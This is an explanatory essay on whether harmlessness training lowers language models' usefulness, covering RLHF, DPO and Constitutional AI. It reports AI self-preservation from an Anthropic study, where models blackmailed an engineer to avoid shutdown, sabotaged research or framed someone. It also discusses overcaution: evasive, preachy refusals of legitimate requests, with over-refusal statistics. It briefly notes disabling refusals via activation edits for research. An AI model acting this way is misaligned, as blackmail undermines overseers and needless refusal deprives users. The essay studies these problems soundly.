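# Does training language models to be harmless make them less useful?

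## What harmlessness training can cost and how the cost is measured

Harmlessness training teaches a language model not to produce content that hurts people or help anyone cause harm. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Without harmlessness training, a model will readily follow malicious instructions, so developers train it to decline some requests. Users have long complained that this makes models worse at everything else, and researchers still disagree about how much it does.

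Developers want a model that refuses to help a user kill a person, and explains why, but tells a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, without lecturing. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) built a test suite from requests that look alike in this way, because some models of the time handled them badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these training methods, reprints a reply in which an early chat model declines to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

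### Three different costs

Harmlessness training can make a model less useful in three ways. The one people notice is false refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request. The model can also give worse answers, with more hedging, more apologies and less of what the user wanted. Or it can lose skill at work that has nothing to do with harm, such as arithmetic or coding, because training alters the same network that holds those skills. The first two are losses of helpfulness, and the third is a loss of capability. All three are performance costs, but a claim that harmlessness training has "no cost" usually rests on a test of only one.

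They do come apart. In December 2023 the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 stood fourth on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for the general quality of a model's answers. Röttger and colleagues gave the same model 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous. It fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have missed this entirely. (Training was not the sole culprit. When the researchers removed Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, full refusals fell to 14%.)

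A model's skill can also fall without any harmlessness training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, got worse at public language benchmarks, and Lambert describes how OpenAI fixed this by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the later training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT for harmlessness. So a drop in benchmark scores after a safety-trained model's release is little evidence by itself that harmlessness training caused it. Showing that requires a second model that went through the same training without the harmlessness data.

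These drawbacks are usually called the "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that is competent and one that is also robustly trying to do what its user wants. The *alignment tax* page on the discussion forum LessWrong uses the term more broadly, to include extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in language models as the difference in test scores with and without an intervention. Their intervention was a long prompt full of polite, helpful example conversations. They found little tax on large models but warned that heavier interventions might still lower performance, a caveat that people tend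 to omit when they cite the result.

### How the training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss (the number that training reduces) is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. In harmlessness training, some of the good answers are refusals. The training data includes no examples of answers to avoid.

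Preference learning supplies both. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits those choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for a pair in which people preferred the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

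$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, its predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the winner scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

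The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a model that optimises hard against it finds answers that score well and are no good. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

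Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new model behaves exactly like that copy and grows as their behavior diverges. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. A high $\beta$ protects old skills but also limits the changes developers want. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026, though its strength varies widely. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A difference of 0.1 points shifts a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%, and Bai and colleagues suspected they could have left the penalty out.

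Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the RLHF objective above implies a reward for every answer, which one can read off from the language model's own probabilities. Putting that reward into the pairwise loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

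The first fraction is the winning answer's current probability divided by its probability in the starting model. The second is the same ratio for the losing answer. Before training, both equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss is again 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The loss falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. With a larger $\beta$, smaller changes in probability would lower the loss by the same amount, which is how DPO limits drift in place of the drift penalty. Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

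The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the winning answer becomes less probable, as long as the losing answer's probability drops faster. Some developers add a supervised term on the winning answer to prevent this.

None of these formulas has a term for harm, so the model learns about harm only from the preference pairs. If the preferred answer to every alarming-looking prompt is a refusal, the model can achieve a low loss by refusing anything that looks alarming, including a programmer's question about how to kill a stuck process.

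### How Anthropic met the conflict in 2022

In work published in April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hired crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) to talk with a language model and choose between pairs of its replies. The model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. To collect helpfulness data, workers asked for assistance with any text task and picked the better reply. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so that they could keep probing its weaknesses. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

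A preference model (Anthropic's name for the reward model) trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. When trained mainly on the harmlessness set, for example, it systematically preferred unhelpful answers to helpful ones. Training on a mixture of both sets fixed this for the preference model.

The assistants were harder to fix. Many early versions gave the same overblown response to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Few of these responses would count as refusals, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect them, but they made the assistants far less useful. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The model's scores on hostile prompts had reached the very top of the range in the human data, while its scores on ordinary requests were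 in the middle.

The researchers' explanation is persuasive. To score well on a hostile prompt, a model needs only to recognise it and give a reply such as "I can't answer that." Helping somebody takes far more skill, so the model learns to refuse more easily than it learns to help. The data collection made this worse because workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, which left few examples of a good response to a bad request after the opening exchange. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user round, but the comparisons taught the model only what to avoid. As a partial remedy, the team raised the share of helpfulness prompts in training.

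In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. The assistant became so evasive that one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. This was a main reason for the paper's new method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers.

### What each measure misses

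Anthropic judged those assistants mostly by Elo scores, a system from chess. People compare the answers of two models, and a formula converts the share of wins into a gap in points $\Delta$:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so judges prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. They prefer it 76% of the time when the gap is 200 points, and with no gap the split is 50%. As with reward scores, only differences are meaningful, so an Elo of 150 shows whether a model is good or bad only in comparison with another model on the same scale.

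An Elo score averages over whatever people happened to ask, so rare but serious failures barely change it. If two models are equally good except that one refuses one legitimate request in twenty and loses every time it does, that model's win rate against the other is 47.5%, a deficit of about 17 Elo points. Most readers would overlook a gap that small, but a user would notice a pointless refusal every twentieth question.

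The crowdworkers who judge models' answers can also misjudge them. Askell and colleagues found that crowdworkers could barely distinguish a 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size. The researchers did not believe the two were equally capable, and blamed limited instructions and the workers' incentive to finish quickly. In the 2022 project, workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

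A more direct measure of harmlessness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate also depends on which prompts the testers chose, what they counted as harmful, how reliable their judge was, and how many tries each attack got. The number of tries alone can outweigh everything else. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try has a 92% success rate if testers make fifty independent attempts and count any success. Two papers' rates are therefore rarely comparable unless the papers share a protocol.

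The false refusal rate is meant to catch a model that refuses safe requests. Röttger and colleagues paired their 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, so that a model could not pass by refusing everything or by complying with everything. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means a model with a low false refusal rate can still give terrible answers. The prompts were also written to trip models up, so a rate of 38% on this test does not mean 38% in daily use. Some cases are arguable as well. *OR-Bench* (2024), a larger benchmark of the same kind, borrows from OpenAI the example of a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods. The model is supposed to answer, though a thief could send the same message.

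The two rates are more informative together than alone, and signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, is a standard way to combine them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses it to separate how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones from how willing it is to refuse in general. For example, suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. If it became more willing to refuse but no better at telling the two apart, it might refuse 98% of unsafe requests and 29% of safe ones, and its attack success rate would fall from 10% to 2%.

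Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the system prompt mostly produced this sort of shift across 13 models. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while discernment changed by smaller and less consistent amounts. The result shows how easily a safety gain can be a change of threshold. It doesn't settle what harmlessness training does, because they varied prompts, not training, and tested the three proprietary models on only about 30 requests each. They also note that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, which penalizes a model for doing what a careful person might do with the shopkeeper.

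Capability is usually measured by benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. This doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it does depend on format. Askell and colleagues found that layout details on one word-prediction test changed scores much more than their alignment prompt did. Preference training also narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so a rigidly formatted test can show a loss when only the model's style has changed. More often, benchmarks miss a real loss, because their questions seldom touch on anything sensitive and a model can keep its full score while still refusing a programmer's harmless request. Bai and colleagues could report both "essentially no cost to performance", based on their larger models' benchmark results, and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the same paper because the two findings concern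 different costs.

Many newer studies use a model as the judge, which is cheap and fast, but a model judge can overrate well-written answers. Anthropic's researchers gave their preference model two replies to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and confident but wrongly said there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). The preference model scored the wrong reply much higher. The risk is greater when the judge also supplies the training signal. In another experiment, the team split its data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores diverged, and the one used in training rated the assistant higher.

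### The frontier, and two claims that sound alike

A model can become more harmless just by refusing more requests, so a single score for either harmlessness or helpfulness is not enough to judge a training method. Researchers instead plot the two against each other and look at the frontier, the curve of the highest harmlessness a method reaches at each level of helpfulness. A better training method moves this curve outward, while refusing more only moves a model along it.

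Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness has an Elo score of 100 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Standard preference learning changes these scores to 40 and 80, while a new method changes them to 40 and 120. The new method is a real improvement over standard preference learning because it produces a less harmful model at equal helpfulness. But both methods lower helpfulness by 60 points, so in a head-to-head test on ordinary requests, people would prefer the original model about 59% of the time. It would therefore be false to say that the new method causes no loss of helpfulness compared with a model that had no harmlessness training. A plot of these two scores also does not show the model's capability.

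The main result Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* is that models trained on AI judgements of harm were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgements.

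## How a model is trained on its own critiques and revisions

Constitutional AI starts with an assistant that will help with almost anything. For the December 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues took models that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, and used them to produce harmless models without having people label harmful answers. People supplied a short list of written principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples. Models first rewrote harmful answers and then judged between pairs of answers.

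### From a harmful answer to a training example

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model agrees at once and recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a prewritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical, toxic, dangerous or illegal in that reply. The model answers that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Another prewritten instruction tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new version strongly advises against the hack and warns the user of legal trouble.

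The researchers then fine-tune a model on only the user's question and the rewritten reply, leaving out the earlier drafts and critiques. The model learns to give the better reply directly, so a finished Constitutional AI model doesn't criticise its own drafts when it talks to users.

Some newer methods have the model continue to critique and revise its drafts after training. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write a draft, check it against a whole set of principles, decide whether to keep or revise it, and then give a final answer.

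A revised reply has the same form as an original one, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many cover harm in general. Others cover something specific, such as sexism, help with crimes, or content unsuitable for young children, and one concerns whether the reply sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. The researchers admit that they chose the principles ad hoc.

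The revision instructions call for a new answer with the harmful content removed, and none of them calls for a refusal, which is probably why the revised answers were rarely evasive. But none of the 16 principles covers whether the answer is useful to the user, so the process has no check against revisions that become vaguer or preachier.

The harmful prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a model generated another 140,335 in the same style, for a total of 182,831. The researchers collected four revised answers per prompt and trained on all 731,324, including the early revisions.

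The researchers started from a pretrained model that had never been an assistant, rather than from the helpful assistant that had written the revisions. The revisions were all replies to hostile users, so they added 135,296 ordinary requests written by people to the training data, with two answers to each from the helpful assistant.

The fine-tuned model is mainly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. If a model never objects politely to harmful requests, there are no such answers to reward. Fine-tuning on revisions makes these answers common before reinforcement learning begins, which shortens that stage of training.

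### Judging between pairs of answers

In the next stage the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another network, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The principle is drawn at random from a list of 16, which is different from the list of 16 used for revisions.

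The researchers read off the probability the feedback model gives to each option as the next piece of text, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Suppose it gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.10, with the rest spread over other continuations. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives 75% and 25%. Bai and colleagues used percentages like these as the training target, called a *soft label*, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) was more probable.

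The difference shows up in what the preference model learns. If $p$ is the label's probability that (A) is better, the usual loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the preference model gives the two answers. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary RLHF loss, and the preference model can always lower it by widening the gap between the scores. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at one particular gap:

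$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a label of 75%, the best gap between the two scores is 1.1 points, and training narrows any wider gap. A pair that the feedback model rates nearly equal therefore gets nearly equal scores, whereas a hard label would push the scores apart as if one option were clearly better. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results. They attributed this to the feedback model being well calibrated, so that when it gave an option a 75% chance, it was right about 75% of the time.

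The researchers also had the feedback model, in this case the helpful assistant, reason step by step before choosing between two responses. On a test of 438 comparisons, this made the larger models noticeably better at picking the right answer. But the model usually ends its reasoning by stating its choice, and its probabilities then jump to nearly 0 or 1. Training on a 99% label pushes the two responses' scores toward a gap of 4.6 points, even though the choice may have been close. Models trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses.

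To fix this, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, raising anything below 40% to 40% and lowering anything above 60% to 60%. With these limits, the preference model was trained towards a score gap of at most 0.41 points between two answers. They had first tried limits of 20% and 80%, which allow a gap of 1.39 points, but those helped only slightly. Since almost every label had been near 0 or 1, almost every label must have ended up at exactly 40% or 60%. The preference model could still learn which answer had won, but not how clearly. The researchers chose the limits by looking at the quality and variety of the answers and reported no measured difference between the settings.

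Newer judges also become more certain when they explain their reasoning first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name the better of two answers, with and without an explanation first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its judgements fell from 0.065 without the explanation to 0.002 with it. When judges gave each answer a numerical score, explaining first often made them less accurate. Smaller judges that had to name a winner, as Anthropic's feedback model did, usually became more accurate. So reasoning offered Anthropic a gain in accuracy, as long as it could avoid the false confidence.

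Clamping may also have helped protect helpfulness, though Bai and colleagues don't argue this. The same preference model also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, in which a person picked the more helpful response. Those labels always reward a wider gap between the two responses' scores, while a clamped harmlessness label stops rewarding a wider gap at 0.41 points. Each harmlessness comparison therefore affected the scores less than each helpfulness comparison did.

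The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF, and over-training causes problems here too. Models trained for too long scolded users or ended most replies to hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

### What protects helpfulness

The main protection against a loss of helpfulness is a large supply of training data that has nothing to do with harm. Bai and colleagues mixed it in at every stage:

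| Stage | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Helpfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 731,324 revisions, written by a model | 270,592 answers, written by a model | 27% |
| Preference model | 182,831 comparisons, judged by a model | 135,296 comparisons, judged by people | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 673,973 prompts | 609,596 prompts | 47% |

The other possible safeguards were weak. This project reused the reinforcement learning settings from Anthropic's April 2022 work, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model was again tiny. The principles for judging pairs of answers offered only a little protection. Three of the 16 mention helpfulness, and three, including one of those, warn against answers that are preachy, over-reactive or condescending. Otherwise, the principles are mostly about choosing answers that are less harmful, more ethical or more polite.

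The researchers reported no run without the helpfulness data, so their results don't show how much helpfulness that data preserved. The best indirect evidence is from the April 2022 project, where a preference model trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons systematically preferred unhelpful answers. Reinforcement learning against such a model would have taught the assistant to be unhelpful.

Constitutional AI depends on human feedback more than its reputation suggests. It replaces human judgements of harm, but people made all 135,296 helpfulness judgements. The assistant that wrote the revisions and the sample answers had also learned to be helpful from human comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected that a later version could do without human labels for helpfulness too, but they didn't attempt it.

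The mixture also contains ordinary requests and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, but the researchers did not set out to collect harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A model trained on this data has to generalise from the other two kinds of prompt when a user asks how to kill a Python process.

### What the revisions contribute

Bai and colleagues scored the first answers and all four revisions with preference models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores from a preference model trained only on helpfulness fell. A model trained on both kinds of judgement gave higher scores each time, so by that measure the gain in harmlessness outweighed the loss in helpfulness. The researchers warn that high scores from these preference models are less reliable. After reading samples, they thought the first revision removed most of the harm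 and later ones made only minor improvements.

The falling helpfulness scores are an imperfect measure of how much usefulness a model loses through harmlessness training. All the prompts were hostile, and a preference model trained only on helpfulness rewards doing what the user asked, so an answer that stops recommending a hacking app should score lower. The scores can't distinguish drops like this from drops caused by worse answers.

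Some answers did get worse. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first answer gives practical tips. The first revision explains that stealing is wrong and illegal, and suggests food banks and assistance programmes for people who can't afford groceries. That is a good answer, but the process runs for three more rounds. In the second critique, the model calls the answer perfect. In the third, it says the assistant should mention that theft is illegal, which the assistant had already done. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle about children had been drawn for that round. The last revision therefore leaves out the law and ends with a reminder to always act in an ethical and respectful manner. It is no safer than the first revision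 and slightly more patronising.

Bell and colleagues let their models keep a draft unchanged, and a third of the examples in the first phase of training show this. During reinforcement learning, a judge also compares the model's drafts with those of the original model and penalises the model if its drafts are worse. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for writing bad drafts and then improving them.

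The number of principles made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues kept all 16 because they expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help in reinforcement learning, but they did not measure the variety.

The researchers also tested whether the critique is needed by asking the model to revise its answer without criticising it first. Smaller models' revisions were less harmful when they wrote a critique first. At 52 billion parameters, the two approaches scored about the same, with critiques very slightly ahead. The large model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful anyway. Apparently, a model of that size needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent,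 but that is a weak reason if the critiques are often wrong and the revisions are about as harmless without them.

Small models can fail at the critique step. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 90 harmful prompts and no fine-tuning. They first disabled the models' refusals by editing their internal activations. The two models built on Meta's Llama gave much less harmful answers after revision, although one of them, Llama 3.1, often identified the harm but added a warning instead of removing it. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify harmful answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve those answers.

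Model size may not explain all of this. Disabling refusals also damaged some of the models, and Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The effect of the instructions' wording is more relevant to whether harmlessness training makes models less useful. In early trials, the loop flagged and rewrote answers that were already harmless. Chacón Menke and Tan prevented this by listing the categories of harm and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".

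There is better evidence that repeated revision removes harm. *Statutory AI* (2026) applied four rounds of Anthropic's loop, again without fine-tuning. This cut the tested models' vulnerability by at least 42 percentage points, according to both model judges, and a version that also used legal norms cut it by at least 52 points. Those figures are for answers that had just been through the loop, so they don't show how much of the improvement a model would keep after training on such answers, or how the training would affect its answers to ordinary requests.

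### The rewrite step in 2026

Anthropic still trains its models on answers rewritten to follow a constitution, and in May 2026 it published an experiment in which the rewriting had a very large effect. The experiment concerned a new kind of behaviour, which Anthropic had studied earlier in *Agentic misalignment*. That study placed models in fictional situations where they acted on their own, with access to things like company email, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short summary of the later work, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic traced the problem to the safety training data for Claude 4, nearly all of which consisted of chats where the model had no tools. What the model learned from those chats did not carry over to situations where it could act.

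The full account is by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. They built it in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections small enough for separate prompts to address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
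3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Sample an answer, using a temporary system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios, averaged over three kinds: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. After training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of rewritten advice, it misbehaved in about 1%. When the researchers left out only the review of the prompts in step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they left out only the final rewrite, it was 19%, slightly below the 22% before training.

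This result is compatible with the 2022 finding that critiques made little difference to a large model. Bai and colleagues dropped only the critique and kept the revision, whereas Kutasov and colleagues dropped both the review and the revision. The later experiment therefore shows that rewriting was essential, but not whether Claude needed to criticise the answer first.

The rewriting also served a different purpose in 2026, when there was much less harm to remove. In 2022 it had turned tips for thieves into objections to theft, whereas the 2026 answers came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution. A related experiment suggests that the rewrites may have added useful reasoning about values. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it faced scenarios much like the tests and behaved well, and the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.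 When they used examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The near-zero rates come from particular simulations. In the original study, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. The advice data looks nothing like the tests, so the model is less likely to have simply memorised how to pass them. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But in summer 2026 Anthropic ran new simulations on frontier models from six developers, including its own, and described further failures that appear when researchers look for them.

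Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report no scores for helpfulness, false refusals or capability, so their work doesn't show whether the training made the model perform worse. Any drop in performance could well be small, since 3 million tokens is very little training. They also measure only what the model does as an agent, and a lower rate of blackmail doesn't show how often it gives harmful answers in a chat.

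One of their training examples shows why a helpfulness score would have been useful. A security architect for a power grid asks what share of network capacity automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes, and the user wants a recommended number. In the training answer, Claude declines to recommend one because it says operations teams, company leaders and perhaps regulators should decide, and it offers considerations instead. Many people would call that wise, but someone who had asked an expert for a number might find it evasive, and a model trained on thousands of such answers could learn to withhold recommendations as a habit. The researchers did consider over-caution in another part of the project, where Claude's instructions for rewriting documents about the constitution include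 a warning that "it is often worse to refuse to participate". The 2022 revision principles contain no similar warning.

Two other projects did measure capability after training on a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, partly followed Anthropic's recent approach with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They trained it on documents about a constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally by reinforcement learning with a model as judge. Accuracy on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, and IFBench, which tests instruction following, dropped after the documents but recovered to near its original level by the end. As in 2022, the researchers mixed in unrelated work during the later stages, in this case mathematics and coding problems. Although capability recovered, the model trained on two of the three constitutions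 took harmful actions somewhat more often than before in a test of agentic misalignment.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used constitutions to give three small models 11 personalities, from sarcastic to loving, and found little or no effect on common benchmarks. They were training the models' manner, and one of the personalities was deliberately malicious, so this is evidence that a constitution can change how a model talks without lowering its test scores. Those benchmarks don't test whether a constitution can make a model refuse the right requests and still answer the rest.

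## Three views on whether harmlessness must cost performance

Researchers disagree about whether a model can refuse the right requests without getting worse at anything else. Some attribute most of the loss in performance to evasive answers, which developers reward by mistake. Others think part of the loss is unavoidable. People who design training methods tend to think the size of the loss depends on the data and the algorithm. These groups are often talking about different kinds of loss, since the argument over evasion is about helpfulness, while researchers working on training methods mostly measure capability.

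### Blaming evasion

Bai and colleagues developed Constitutional AI partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They wanted an assistant that always explains why it refuses an unethical request. If training rewards such explanations, much of the conflict between harmlessness and usefulness should disappear, because explaining an objection to someone who wants to hack into a wifi network doesn't make the assistant less helpful to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

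Anthropic has since added a second argument, that unhelpfulness is itself a harm. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's current description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that Anthropic considers the risks of overcaution just as real as the risks of harm. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some. A model that won't discuss overdoses produces no harmful text and has an attack success rate of zero, but the child may be worse off. On this view, a needless refusal doesn't make a model more harmless, because it causes a harm that the usual tests don't count.

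In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also say they believe that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of itself. They give the example of a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the user. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then behave that way elsewhere. If so, evasive training data would make answers worse well beyond sensitive topics. They describe this as their present understanding and give no measurements for it.

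Harmlessness can still make a model less useful. Askell and colleagues say that the vast majority of Claude's work, such as coding and writing, involves no fundamental conflict. Where a conflict does arise, they want safety and ethics generally to outweigh helpfulness, and they accept failing to help as a loss that is "sometimes worth it". A toxicologist who needs to know a lethal dose doesn't learn it from a refusal, even one that is courteous and well explained.

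### The case that some cost is unavoidable

Suppose a hundred people send the same question about lethal doses, and two of them mean harm. The model receives the same text every time, so better training can't teach it to refuse only those two. If it always refuses, ninety-eight people lose a legitimate answer, and if it always answers, two people get help with a crime. A developer can check who the users are, or train the model to give a partial answer, but neither removes the tradeoff entirely.

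*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) makes a similar argument about skills. Persuasive and manipulative writing may both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs, choosing an emotionally effective framing and anticipating objections. Advanced chemistry may overlap with the synthesis of dangerous compounds because both use the same knowledge. This is a good argument that legitimate chemists will sometimes go without help, but a weaker one that the model will get worse at chemistry, because harmlessness training can teach a model when to use a skill without removing it.

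Refusal also extends to safe requests that look dangerous. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both from Anthropic's public comparisons. The harmlessness-only models correctly preferred a refusal for almost 99% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. For the safe prompts that resembled them, the models preferred the useful answer only 6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

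Tanwar and Atanasova concluded from the same experiment that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons (individual units in the network). Nearly half of the neurons most active on each kind of data were the same for both, and these shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed model shifted its judgements in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model shifted them in the opposite direction.

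They also report that the mixed models kept only 57% of the specialists' correct judgements on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures overstate the loss, because a judgement counts if *either* specialist got it right, and when two specialists disagree about a pair of answers, one of them must be right. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the mixed models did about as well as the helpfulness-only models, with 88% against 87% on one easy set and 94% against 96% on a harder one. But they did not keep the harmlessness-only models' ability to reject answers that look helpful but miss the instruction. The interference therefore hardly affected ordinary helpfulness, at least in reward models built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards.

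### The case that data and method decide

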